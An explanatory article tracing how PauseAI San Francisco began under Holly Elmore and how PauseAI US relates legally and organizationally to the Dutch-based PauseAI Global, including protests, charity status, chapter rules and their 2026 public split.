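# PauseAI San Francisco: its founding and its place within PauseAI and PauseAI US

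## How the group began: the organizers' own accounts from 2023 and 2024

PauseAI San Francisco is a volunteer group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. It works under PauseAI US, an American nonprofit founded and led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. PauseAI US shares its name and main demand with PauseAI Global, a Dutch foundation that coordinates groups in many countries. Joep Meindertsma started the Dutch organization in 2023 under the name PauseAI. PauseAI's *About Us* page lists Elmore under "National Chapters", but the organizers' own accounts from 2023 and 2024 only partly support the idea that the San Francisco group is a local branch of the Dutch organization.

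The campaign uses "Pause" to mean an international halt to training more powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. In 2023 the limit was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and PauseAI described itself on its Effective Altruism Forum group page as a community of volunteers working towards an international pause on anything more powerful. Elmore gave a similar definition early in 2024 in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview recorded shortly before a protest at OpenAI. She wanted a global halt with no end date, covering any training run that used significantly more resources than existing models had. She would have welcomed a compromise that only slowed development, such as hardware licences, but she thought the simple demand was better to campaign on.

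The word "pause" came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. The companies did not stop, but people who were already worried about AI now had a slogan, and both Meindertsma's organization and Elmore's work began in the weeks after the letter.

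Meindertsma ran Ontola, a Dutch software firm, and had been reading about AI safety for several years, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The organization's history and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) both place its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

### A San Francisco protest before Elmore's

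A list of protests that PauseAI kept on its website in early 2024 dates the Brussels protest to 23 May. It includes two earlier protests, one at Google DeepMind in London from 19 to 22 May and one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

Very little is on record about the San Francisco event. The announcement *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to OpenAI's building on 18th Street for three days from 20 May, asked them to use the hashtag #PauseAI, and billed the picket as the first protest in history about AI safety. Its writers described themselves only as a group of people concerned about AI safety and gave no names. It is unclear whether anyone came. A list of past protests gives a date for the picket, but this is weak evidence that it happened, because whoever kept the list could have copied the date from the announcement.

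Elmore almost certainly did not organize the picket, since she told The Inside View that the protest she held at Meta in September was her first. The picket also doesn't seem to have produced a lasting group. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, an October 2023 conversation that jacobjacob arranged and published, Elmore recalled looking for a campaign to volunteer for. She found people who had started early in other cities, and people in the Bay Area who were interested in politics, but nobody nearby who was willing to campaign in public. If a working PauseAI group had existed in San Francisco that summer, she would very likely have found it.

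### Elmore's proposal of July 2023

Elmore earned a doctorate at Harvard and spent 2014 to 2020 organizing there for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many people in AI safety came from. She then researched the welfare of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. By her own account, she had already stopped believing that wild animal welfare was a promising cause when the open letter appeared. The letter influenced her less than the opinion polls that followed it in April 2023, which found wide public support for a pause. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would not understand the issue. She concluded that this was no longer true and that someone should be appealing to the public directly.

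She left her job and in July asked for six months' salary and expenses on Manifund, a website where donors fund proposed projects. She wanted to organize what she called a people movement for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Her models were the environmental movement and the campaign against nuclear proliferation. She hoped to build a body of voters who knew the outline of the problem without being experts, and proposed reaching them through a discussion forum, articles for the press, demonstrations and local political work. She would do this "particularly in the Bay Area", where she also meant to support and coordinate other groups working on AI regulation.

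She wrote that the money would let her get oriented, help others in the field and "possibly found an org in the next six months". She was not applying as a local organizer for an existing group, and her proposal did not mention PauseAI or Meindertsma. The omission seems odd, because by PauseAI's own list the Dutch organization and its volunteers had already protested in Brussels, London, New York and Melbourne, and she was describing popular campaigning for a moratorium as the most neglected approach to regulating AI. Perhaps she had not heard of these protests, thought them too small to count, or left them out because Manifund could not fund everything a protest movement might do. She edited the text on 7 July to keep only activities that a charity could pay for.

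She gave her reasons for working alone in a comment on Manifund (2023). She argued that AI safety groups were all playing an "inside game" that depended on the goodwill of the AI companies, and said several people had told her they were afraid to do things the companies would dislike. She contrasted this with animal welfare, where pressure from louder groups such as PETA made the quieter negotiators effective. She thought AI safety had no equivalent and that she could provide one, as a newcomer without ties to protect. This argument for a new kind of campaign would have applied just as well if PauseAI had never existed.

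### September 2023: the protest at Meta

The earliest trace of a connection between Elmore and the Dutch organization is in the show notes of *Holly Elmore on AI pause* (2023), a podcast episode about her campaigning published on 12 September 2023. The notes linked to her X account and to PauseAI's server on Discord, the chat platform. So by then someone thought that listeners who liked Elmore's ideas should go to PauseAI, but the link does not show whether she had joined any organization.

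A week later she announced her first protest. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) called on Meta to stop releasing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who has them can remove the safety measures. She named no organization as host. She planned to lead a trip from Berkeley herself, and people could sign up on Facebook or through a form.

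Ten days before the event, the organizer, evidently Elmore, wrote in the comments under *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* that even a dozen people would be a success. She still referred to PauseAI in the third person, pointing out that it had got into *Wired* and the *Guardian* although "each of their protests had less than 10 people".

Others also treated the Meta protest as separate from PauseAI. The advocacy group Campaign for AI Safety (2023) listed both events in a newsletter that September. It put the worldwide protests planned for 21 October, including the one in San Francisco, under #PauseAI, and gave the Meta protest a separate entry that asked readers to "Stand with Holly Elmore". PauseAI included the 29 September protest in its list with the remark "not officially PauseAI", and kept the remark in a later version. This is strong evidence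 that the protest was separate, since PauseAI had the most to gain from claiming it.

The demand may have been part of the reason, because it asked Meta to keep its weights private and did not call for a Pause. At least one commenter planned to come despite being "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that time. Elmore put the turnout at 25, correcting the host of The Inside View, who remembered ten. No independent count has turned up.

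### October 2023: a shared name

*The International PauseAI Protest* (Miller, Elmore and joepio, 2023) appeared within two weeks, on 12 October, and promoted a protest to be held in several countries on 21 October. It is the first text Elmore is known to have signed under the PauseAI name, and she signed it with the founder, Meindertsma, who uses the name joepio on the forum. The third signatory, Joseph Miller, later became PauseAI's lead in Britain. Most of the post consists of open questions about whether a Pause would work and whether protests help. It does not cover the three signatories' relationship to one another, who was in charge of which city, or what using the PauseAI name committed anyone to.

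Eight days later, in her own announcement, *TOMORROW*, Elmore (2023) wrote that "PauseAI and collaborators" were putting on the largest AI safety protest to date. This could mean she was speaking for PauseAI or as one of the collaborators. She named only one collaborator, Align the World, which organized the event in Ottawa. This time the protesters did ask governments for limits on training, ahead of the AI safety summit that Britain was to host at the start of November.

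Sources differ on the size of the October protest. Elmore gave seven locations in six countries, which matches her list of San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The joint post of 12 October gives seven countries, a figure that may come from the September plans. Campaign for AI Safety had listed seven countries then, but four of them (Israel, Belgium, Italy and Germany) were no longer on the programme by the eve of the event. Some notices before the protest gave eight cities, which matches neither list. Seven locations is the best-supported number because it is the only one that comes with a full list of cities from just before the day, and Elmore repeated it a few months later.

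In San Francisco, between 30 and 40 people came, according to an attendee who commented on *TOMORROW*. The attendee already knew roughly four fifths of them from the Bay Area's overlapping communities of effective altruists, AI safety researchers and rationalists (people who gather around a set of blogs and forums about clear thinking), and doubted that the campaign had yet started an independent protest movement. This fits Elmore's description of how she started. The people who came were from her own network, and nothing suggests that Dutch organizers had recruited them.

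Writing the next day, the organizer called the event "the SF PauseAI protest" but called the September one "the Meta protest". Donations still went to her personally. When a reader asked how to help from a distance, the answer was to share the news or give to a GoFundMe that would keep her organizing events. That same month, jacobjacob introduced her as "an independent AI Pause organizer".

A newsletter mentioned the October protest before the Meta protest took place, so planning for the two overlapped. Elmore was probably in touch with the Dutch organizers by mid-September at the latest, rather than working alone until September and then joining PauseAI. She probably kept the Meta protest as her own and put the PauseAI name on the October protest, which was international from the start.

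### February 2024: the protest at OpenAI

By the time of The Inside View interview, Elmore was speaking for an American organization. She said she had expected others to take up public campaigning after the open letter, and when they did not, she "ended up ultimately doing it myself". She was now working on incorporating PauseAI US to do this. The interviewer described her more loosely as running the American front of the Pause AI movement. She was also relying on what Meindertsma's side had built. When asked what listeners could do, she told them to volunteer with her and mentioned a page with templates for writing to politicians, apparently on PauseAI's website. At the end of that month, Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), also a podcast episode, directed listeners to the same site to read about her work.

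On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco as employees left for the day. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* attributed the protest to two groups, Pause AI and No AGI, which opposed building AGI at all, and identified Elmore as the lead organizer of "Pause AI (U.S.)". PauseAI had announced the protest on its website and later moved it to the list of past protests, this time without describing it as unofficial. PauseAI Global still lists it among its milestones, where it is the only San Francisco event.

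The day after the protest, Elmore wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, "I ran a successful protest at OpenAI yesterday." She was responding to a complaint from one of the protesters. Her press release had confused OpenAI's charter with its usage policy, from which the company had just removed a ban on military uses. The protester accused her of misleading people and wanted the effective altruism community to have some check on what she did. Elmore took the blame for the mistake and said she would have her first employee read such texts in future. She denied misleading anyone on purpose and said she had tried hard to correct the error. She also refused the proposed check, saying that her organization, PauseAI US, was not an effective altruist one and did not need that community's approval.

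When someone asked to whom she answered, she mentioned neither Meindertsma nor any rules that PauseAI set for its chapters, as she might have done if PauseAI US had been a branch of the Dutch body. This is limited evidence, because she was upset when she wrote the post and people don't usually set out an organization's governance in a forum post. But it is consistent with everything else she wrote about how the organization began.

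### Chapter or independent start

Both organizations can fairly claim the February protest. Elmore planned it and took responsibility for it, and PauseAI advertised it under a name that Meindertsma had been using since the previous May. PauseAI Global's listing of the protest as a milestone is accurate for a network that takes credit for what its members do. The listing does not show that the network set up the San Francisco group, and PauseAI Global does not quite say that it did. On the same page, it says it grew from a single-country initiative into a network of national organizations, including PauseAI US, "each running their own campaigns".

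Elmore has been consistent about the founding. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, she wrote that she founded PauseAI US because after the letter she saw an approach that nobody was trying. Meindertsma's supporters could fairly dispute that nobody was trying it. The exact date is less clear. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, a profile of her in the online magazine *Foom*, gives it as "2023/2024". The vagueness is reasonable because the organization was one person with a GoFundMe before it was a legal entity.

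The evidence best fits a group that started on its own and later affiliated with PauseAI. Elmore began with her own reasons, donors and volunteers, ran one protest independently of PauseAI, and adopted the name in October 2023 for a joint event. "Chapter" may be a fair word for what the group became, but it is misleading about the origin. A message from the summer of 2023 in which Meindertsma asked her to start something in California would change this picture, as would an agreement about the use of the name. Neither has surfaced, and the posts from that autumn don't specify the terms.

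PauseAI SF is harder to date, because none of these accounts from 2023 and 2024 uses that name for a group distinct from Elmore's own organizing. The closest mention is of "the SF PauseAI protest" in October 2023, which was an event. More than a year later, in an appeal for donations, PauseAI US (2024) promised a protest every quarter, leafleting and a local social event every month, and help for people who wanted to run a local PauseAI US community. It had three staff by then, but the appeal mentions no San Francisco group or organizer. Asked what would happen if the money ran short, Elmore answered that the smallest possible PauseAI US was herself, earning enough to live in the Bay Area.

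## What the legal records and written rules say about the structure

When Elmore and Meindertsma signed a joint protest announcement in October 2023, neither of their organizations legally existed. PauseAI's *Legal Information* dates Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, to 13 February 2024, the day after the protest at OpenAI's headquarters. Elmore was still working on incorporating PauseAI US at that time. She must have used the name in 2023 under an understanding between individuals, because the foundation did not yet exist to license it to her.

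### Two charities and an informal group

A *stichting* has a board but no members or shareholders. PauseAI Global's unpaid board consists of Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. The foundation also has ANBI status, the Dutch tax status for charities, so Dutch taxpayers can deduct their gifts to it. It now dates that status to the day of its founding, but an earlier version of PauseAI's *Legal information* described the status as "in progress", so the tax authorities presumably granted it later and backdated it.

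PauseAI US is a San Francisco nonprofit with its own board and federal tax number (EIN 99-0899650). Nothing on record makes either PauseAI US or PauseAI Global the parent of the other, and Fortune called PauseAI US "a separate organization" in April 2026. The two also fall under different tax systems. Americans can deduct gifts to PauseAI US but generally not gifts to a Dutch foundation like PauseAI Global, so PauseAI US can raise money in the United States without PauseAI Global's help.

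PauseAI SF is almost certainly not a separate legal entity. No registration, board or tax number for it has turned up. PauseAI US recruits volunteers to lead its local groups. It advertised under its own name for leaders in Seattle, Detroit, Miami and other cities on *PauseAI US*, a page on Idealist, a site for nonprofit jobs and volunteering. An older description of the network by PauseAI mentions "local / national legal entities", so a city group could incorporate. But the San Francisco group would gain little by incorporating, since the national organization is in the same city. PauseAI US presumably signs any contracts and accepts any tax-deductible gifts for the group.

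### How PauseAI US became a charity

The first step was incorporation, which was complete by November 2024, when Elmore wrote about the period before the organization was "officially formed". The exact date is unclear. To become a charity for federal tax purposes, an incorporated nonprofit must also apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. While the application is pending, donors generally want to know that they can deduct their gifts.

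While it waited for the IRS to approve its charitable status, PauseAI US used a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts on behalf of a group without that status. Its sponsor was Manifund, the site where Elmore had raised money in 2023. She explained the arrangement in comments under a November 2024 appeal by PauseAI US (2024). Donors who gave through Manifund got a tax deduction, and PauseAI US paid Manifund 5% of its income. Some sponsors also do a group's bookkeeping and taxes, often indefinitely. PauseAI US had its own bookkeeper and tax preparer, so it mainly needed Manifund's tax status, and Elmore planned to end the arrangement as soon as the IRS approved her application.

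The date of the exemption is uncertain. Public records of American charities, which normally give the month of the IRS's approval letter, date it to October 2024. But around the middle of November, Elmore wrote that PauseAI US was still waiting and that the IRS could take several more months. Most likely, the IRS had approved the application a few weeks before she heard about it. The letter would settle the question, but neither it nor the application has been found. Donors could deduct their gifts through Manifund in either case.

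Charitable status limits lobbying, which matters for an organization that wants governments to pause AI development. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, and it's hard to know in advance what counts as substantial. A charity can instead choose a test based on spending (the 501(h) election). Elmore said that Manifund had chosen this test and that PauseAI US had done so in its own application. She put the limit at about 20% of spending but said the real formula was more complicated.

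Under that formula, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a smaller share of anything above that. PauseAI US was planning to spend just under $300,000 a year, so its ceiling would have been just under $60,000. Only a quarter of the allowance can go on what tax law calls grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about particular legislation. PauseAI US did some of this at workshops where people wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Unpaid time doesn't count towards the limit, so a volunteer in San Francisco could write to Congress every weekend without using up any of the allowance.

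Elmore had also applied for 501(c)(4) status for a second organization, the PauseAI US Action Fund. Such an organization can lobby without a spending limit, but donors can't deduct their gifts. She expected this application to take longer than the first. She didn't think she would need the fund for a while, but she wanted it in place so she could eventually raise money for lobbying without restrictions. It is unclear whether the IRS has approved the application.

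### What membership means on paper

None of this rules out a chapter relationship. Under PauseAI Global's rules, a national group typically has its own legal entity, website and social media accounts, and is responsible for national strategy, lobbying and local communities. In return for funding, publicity material and coaching, national groups are "expected to follow the PauseAI strategy" while adapting it to local conditions. The coaching comes with monitoring to keep each group in line with the global strategy. To start a group, a volunteer opens a project on the Discord server and contacts PauseAI Global's oversight team, which provides a pauseai.info email address.

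PauseAI US fits the first half of this description better than the second. It has a legal entity and coordinates local groups, and in 2024 it described its protests as in line with "the PauseAI proposal", the network's policy document. But it has its own web domain, email addresses, Discord server and newsletter, so it does not depend on PauseAI Global for the resources offered under the rules. In her 2024 comments, Elmore referred to the leadership "across the PauseAIs".

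The rules became stricter after PauseAI Global changed its leadership in December 2025. Meindertsma stayed on the board, and Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, became chief executive. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he had joined in November 2023 and ran the French chapter until his promotion. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds that Matilda da Rui and Fournes published around June 2026, gives the fullest account of the reorganization. Before the reorganization, about twenty people shaped the organization's direction, with different subsets at each meeting. A small paid executive team replaced them, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders now give their views through an advisory council. Decisions moved from Discord to a shared database, under the rule that if something is not written down,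 "it does not exist".

The main document is the Federation Charter, which PauseAI Global issued as version 1.0 on 26 March 2026 (PauseAI, 2026). The Charter defines a local group as an informal gathering of people who want to organize under the PauseAI banner. A local group needs approval from the leader of its country's chapter, or from PauseAI Global's organizing director, before it can use the network's resources or appear on its website. A chapter is a "formally recognised, accountable unit" that can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team together. It gets more support than a local group and has more obligations. PauseAI SF clearly fits the definition of a local group. If PauseAI US were a chapter, Elmore, as its leader, would be the person to approve PauseAI SF.

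The Charter promises to respect the "sovereignty" of groups and chapters, but other documents give PauseAI Global considerable power over them. According to da Rui and Fournes, every chapter adopts a set of core documents, including the network's values, public positions and code of conduct, which it may add to but not contradict. Chapters use the name under a brand licence that PauseAI Global can revoke. The foundation was also trying to bring the domains and social media accounts that chapters rely on under its own control, but had not finished. Da Rui and Fournes present these powers mainly as protection against chapters drifting from the mission or being taken over by outsiders.

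PauseAI Global also began to supervise chapters more closely. In a newer version of the national-group rules, it asks chapter leaders to meet the organizing director every month and to share notes from their strategy meetings. It also sets recruitment targets, such as five sign-ups a month for a chapter with up to 20 active members, but accepts that not every chapter will meet them. According to PauseAI Global's current list of staff roles, the organizing director, Irina Tavera, "manages National Directors".

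The PauseAI code of conduct is mostly about harassment and safety at events, and its penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban. It also includes the instruction "Critique ideas, not people". Da Rui and Fournes say every member signs it. The code covers PauseAI's events, online platforms and community forums, so it is doubtful whether it would apply to a national leader's posts on a personal X account, even if that leader had signed it.

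### Whether PauseAI US has signed anything

No signed agreement between the two organizations has turned up. Elmore began using the name more than two years before both the Charter and the December 2025 reorganization, so she didn't need either to operate. PauseAI Global's list of national chapters still included her after Fournes took over, and another version of the page from the same period lists her under PauseAI's "National Leaders". This is some evidence that PauseAI Global considered her part of the network, but it doesn't show that she accepted its rules. There is also no sign that Tavera ever managed her.

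The appeal by da Rui and Fournes suggests the opposite. It opens with a note that it does not cover PauseAI US, which it calls "a distinct entity" with its own leaders and a "different" approach. Being a distinct entity with its own leaders is consistent with membership, since national groups were expected to be both under the older rules. The different approach is harder to reconcile with membership, because a chapter may not contradict the network's positions or messaging. The appeal's history of the network names chapters in Britain, France, Germany, Australia, Czechia, Romania and Spain, but not the American one. PauseAI UK, by contrast, organized a training conference in Brussels in February 2026 on PauseAI Global's behalf.

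The best evidence on whether PauseAI US had a licence to use the PauseAI name is what PauseAI Global did when the relationship broke down. Around the beginning of September 2026, its chief executive emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A recipient posted the email on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. If PauseAI US had held a revocable licence, the obvious step would have been to revoke it. The commenters instead discussed whether PauseAI Global should change its own name, or whether a funder could persuade Elmore to give up the PauseAI name and start a new organization with a more combative one. PauseAI Global may have had a licence and chosen to avoid a legal fight, but it seems more likely that PauseAI US never signed one.

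### The dispute over the shared name

The break followed a public argument that began in the comments under the June appeal. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, wrote that nobody could evaluate PauseAI Global without understanding "the actions of its US branch", and that one sentence about a distinct entity was not enough. Kasten thought the appeal's history was incomplete because it left out how the two bodies had developed together, and said an organization asking for money should be more candid about this.

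Kasten also objected to Elmore's public criticism of individuals in AI safety, including Kasten, for associating with AI companies. Kasten had asked both organizations to stand up against it and said that both had refused. Kasten quoted a post in which Elmore said that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". If so, PauseAI US can't treat them as a private matter, and PauseAI Global has to deal with them for as long as it shares the name. Another commenter, without taking sides, similarly said that whatever either organization does will reflect on the other, and that disclaimers won't prevent this without a name change.

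Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, replied for the organization. Cuba defended telling people who join AI companies that their work is morally wrong, arguing that they otherwise hear mostly praise on social media. Cuba shared that view and would extend it to the companies' sales and design staff. But Cuba denied that Elmore's posts were the leadership's top priority, saying that the priority was to get volunteers across the country to meet with the local offices of their members of Congress. Kasten and another commenter thought this reply avoided the complaint, which was about personal attacks and not about whether working at an AI company is wrong.

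A reader was considering a donation to PauseAI US, partly because it was a 501(c)(3), and Cuba had joined the discussion to offer that reader a call. One commenter drily questioned how distinct the two organizations were, given that one was raising funds under the other's appeal.

PauseAI Global's staff answered Kasten more cautiously. They said that the shared history was not central to an overview of their own organization, and that including PauseAI US would blur a distinction people already found confusing. They promised to say more within days. On LessWrong, where another reader had asked why PauseAI US was a different organization, a staff member left the full reply to Fournes, who was on leave and knew the history better. Fournes returned and answered questions about funding and strategy, but Fournes's posts and comments up to September 2026 include no account of the shared history.

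Kasten's complaint about the history is largely right. The two organizations shared a name and protests in their first months, and donors would want to know about the American group when reading a history of the network. "US branch" is a less accurate description of that group. Kasten acknowledged the organizations' "formal independence" in a later comment, but still insisted that they had been closely linked at the start.

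According to the September email, the break was over conduct. PauseAI Global endorsed "pointing out harmful actions" but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. In the June appeal, it had already refused to ally itself with groups whose tactics undermined its long-term aims. Several commenters disliked Elmore's posts but still objected to condemning attacks on character, because they thought people must be able to discuss whether AI company leaders are trustworthy. Others thought she was right to be harsh, or that the movement needed both a confrontational and a conciliatory organization, preferably under different names. A British volunteer said they had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they believed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach.

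The email disendorsed the "current" leadership of PauseAI US, which leaves room for reconciliation under different leadership. It also said that PauseAI Global looked forward to working with US supporters, so PauseAI Global evidently did not mean to leave all work in the country to Elmore. The choice is confusing for volunteers. In *Best way to start a local group*, a former PauseAI volunteer described applying to start a local chapter and realizing only afterwards that the application had gone to PauseAI US. After a month without an answer, the volunteer was wondering whether to start an American chapter of PauseAI instead.

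No statement from PauseAI SF about the break has turned up. Its volunteers are free to work with either organization, but the group has no legal identity of its own and no separate agreement with PauseAI Global. While it works under PauseAI US, its standing in the international network depends on PauseAI US's relationship with PauseAI Global, which PauseAI Global has publicly ended.

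## Organizers and volunteers: what postings, event pages and press reports show

PauseAI US had three staff in November 2024 and at least three in mid-2026, and it leaves most of the work in each city to volunteers.

### The paid staff

In its November 2024 appeal, PauseAI US listed Elmore as executive director, Lee Green as director of operations and Felix De Simone as organizing director. Green had just joined after more than twenty years in consulting, including work for over forty nonprofits and similar organizations. Green was to sort out operations and legal compliance so that Elmore could spend her time on strategy and fundraising. De Simone had organized effective altruists at the University of Chicago and run climate canvassing campaigns.

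PauseAI US is a San Francisco nonprofit, and Elmore lives in Berkeley, according to Fortune, but De Simone, who was in charge of its organizing, had been in Washington since August 2024. By November he had spoken to 16 congressional offices and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. When a prospective donor asked why anyone should expect him to be good at lobbying, he said he had met with about 60 state legislative offices during environmental campaigns in Massachusetts and California.

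Elmore and De Simone still held the same jobs in mid-2026, and Alvaro Cuba was development director, a title that usually means fundraising. No source from 2026 mentions Green, who had probably left. De Simone still did much of his work in Washington. For PauseCon, PauseAI US's conference there in April 2026, he arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. No other staff changes are known, even after PauseAI Global publicly broke with the American leadership in September.

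Elmore and De Simone also had roles in the international network. PauseAI named Elmore in an undated draft of its team list as leader of its protest team, which set dates for international protests and supplied local organizers with materials. De Simone led the lobbying team, and another draft listed him as leader of the team in which local organizers exchanged information. The same people therefore helped run both organizations for a while, which supports Dave Kasten's complaint about the missing history.

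### How a local group works

PauseAI US's *Volunteer Opportunity*, a notice on Idealist, lists local group leader as an unpaid role that takes 5 to 15 hours a week. The leader recruits and coordinates volunteers, collects petition signatures, meets with elected officials, gets to know local activists and journalists, and promotes events on social media. The notice also mentions "direct actions" and gives workshops and public events as examples, though activists often use the phrase for breaking the law.

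Leaders have to stay in regular contact with the national office and fit their work into its campaigns. Elmore told Fortune that the organization vets its volunteers and keeps tight control over its messaging. This is presumably easier with group leaders, who apply for the job, than with people who turn up to an event.

De Simone posted a call for leaders in April 2025 with a somewhat smaller time commitment, 5 to 10 hours a week. PauseAI US wanted people who knew something about AI governance, but said it would welcome undergraduates with only a few months of campus organizing experience. It offered students a summer internship with similar duties and regular training workshops.

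The international network, PauseAI, recommends much the same activities in its guide to local organizing: drinks, film screenings, letter-writing workshops, flyering, protests and meetings with congressional offices. Congressional meetings are useful only to Americans, so at least part of the guide was meant for groups in the United States.

### How many groups there are

PauseAI US reported local groups in nine cities in the Idealist notice and 15 groups in another recruitment notice, *MICHIGAN local group leader*. A third listing, *Local Group Leader*, gives 20 cities, but its text is an AI-generated summary of the organization's own advertisement.

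None of the three has a date. The Michigan notice describes H.B. 4668, a state AI safety bill from June 2025, as just introduced, so the figure of 15 probably dates from that summer. The figure of nine is presumably earlier and the figure of 20 later. By PauseCon in April 2026 there were about 30 groups, and the organization hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year.

PauseAI US gives the highest figure on an undated page on the donation site Every.org, where it says it has founded over 50 local groups in 25 states. Some of these may no longer be active, since volunteer groups often fade when a leader moves away or loses interest. On the same page, PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. These self-reported figures make rapid growth since 2025 very likely, but they are weak evidence of how much a typical group does.

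### What PauseAI SF does

Most of the evidence about PauseAI SF's recent activity comes from three pages on Luma, an event-booking site. The group holds an informal happy hour every three weeks on the back patio of Teeth, a bar on Mission Street, for people interested in PauseAI.

PauseAI SF also invited people to hand out flyers and collect petition signatures at the farmers market by the Ferry Building, and four had signed up for the event, *PauseAI Farmers Market Flyering*. It's unclear whether the group keeps to the monthly schedule that PauseAI US promised donors.

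The best-attended of the three events was a book discussion at Manny's, a venue in the Mission District. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The evening included a public reading, a discussion of what people could do, and time to socialize. PauseAI SF's *"If Anyone Builds, Everyone Dies" book discussion* lists an attendance of 30, about as many as came to Elmore's October 2023 protest.

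The book, described as new in the invitation, came out in September 2025, so the discussion probably took place that autumn. It is the earliest event under the name PauseAI SF that can be dated even roughly. The group may well be older, since Elmore and her volunteers had been holding events in the city for two years by then.

Based on these numbers, the group appears to have a small core of active volunteers and a few dozen people who will come to an evening event that interests them. The numbers are rough at best, because some people sign up for free events and stay home, while others come without signing up. The happy hour and flyering pages both link to the PauseAI US website, which is consistent with the group working under PauseAI US.

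The group's current leader is unknown. The flyering page gives a volunteer's contact details, but that volunteer may only be handling questions about the event. Elmore lives across the bay and could be leading the group herself, though nothing confirms this. There is also no membership figure, and no sign of whether the group meets with San Francisco's representatives, as local groups are supposed to.

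### Who organized the 2026 protests in San Francisco

The San Francisco group began with protests, and readers of the November 2024 appeal were asked to sign up for another on 22 November, apparently at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. But in 2026, other groups organized the San Francisco protests that the press covered.

The main one was Stop the AI Race, a separate campaign. Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Elmore for The Inside View in 2024, organized its protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. Elmore and Soares spoke there, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred.

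A much larger march followed on 11 July, when hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). The event page lists Stop The AI Race as the organizer. Hunter photographed a giant orange "PAUSE AI" banner outside OpenAI, which shows that supporters of a Pause attended but not whether PauseAI SF brought them.

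The march's demand differed slightly from PauseAI's. Stop the AI Race wanted the head of every leading AI company to promise to pause if all the others did, while PauseAI US and PauseAI SF want governments to impose a halt by treaty. Someone could easily support both, and Elmore's speech in March suggests she did not see the two campaigns as rivals.

On 17 September about two dozen people protested outside Dreamforce, a technology conference held by the software company Salesforce. Stop the AI Race probably organized this protest too, judging by the title of Torrez (2026), *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The evidence is weaker than for July because the phrase is also a slogan, so the title may not refer to the group.

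A different organization, Irreplaceable, arranged the rally at OpenAI on 20 October as part of a walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions had launched the nonprofit in August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) again reported about two dozen protesters in San Francisco. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke, and some of the signs were about data centers' use of water.

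PauseAI SF may have sent people to any of these protests, but there is no evidence that it organized one. The protest that PauseAI US is known to have held in 2026 was at the Capitol in Washington, during PauseCon. PauseAI US's most visible work had moved to Congress, while newer organizations were leading protests outside the AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

### The split with Stop AI

Stop AI, a San Francisco group, also protests at AI companies but, unlike PauseAI, has been willing to break the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who launched it in 2024, had been involved in PauseAI. Stop AI (2025) also named Derek Allen as a co-founder in a press release for a protest at OpenAI.

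Reichstadter is listed as leader of the Mass Mobilization Team in an old draft of the team list, probably from before the split. PauseAI had set up the team to help people start and join local groups. He had a long history of civil disobedience, including climbing a Washington bridge in 2022 to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

"I kicked them out," Elmore told Fortune of Kirchner and Reichstadter. She said they had pushed for illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. No account of the split by either man has been found, and they might say they left. It is unclear what Elmore expelled them from. She could exclude them from her own events and from PauseAI US, but Reichstadter's team belonged to the international network, where she was one of several team leaders. Someone there presumably agreed with her or replaced him. In a later draft of the list, Maxime Fournes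 leads "Project MM", which may be Reichstadter's team.

The disagreement Elmore described was about breaking the law. PauseAI bans both violence and lawbreaking. Stop AI accepted the ban on violence but rejected the ban on lawbreaking. At PauseCon in 2026, PauseAI US was still telling volunteers to be nonviolent and to follow the law scrupulously.

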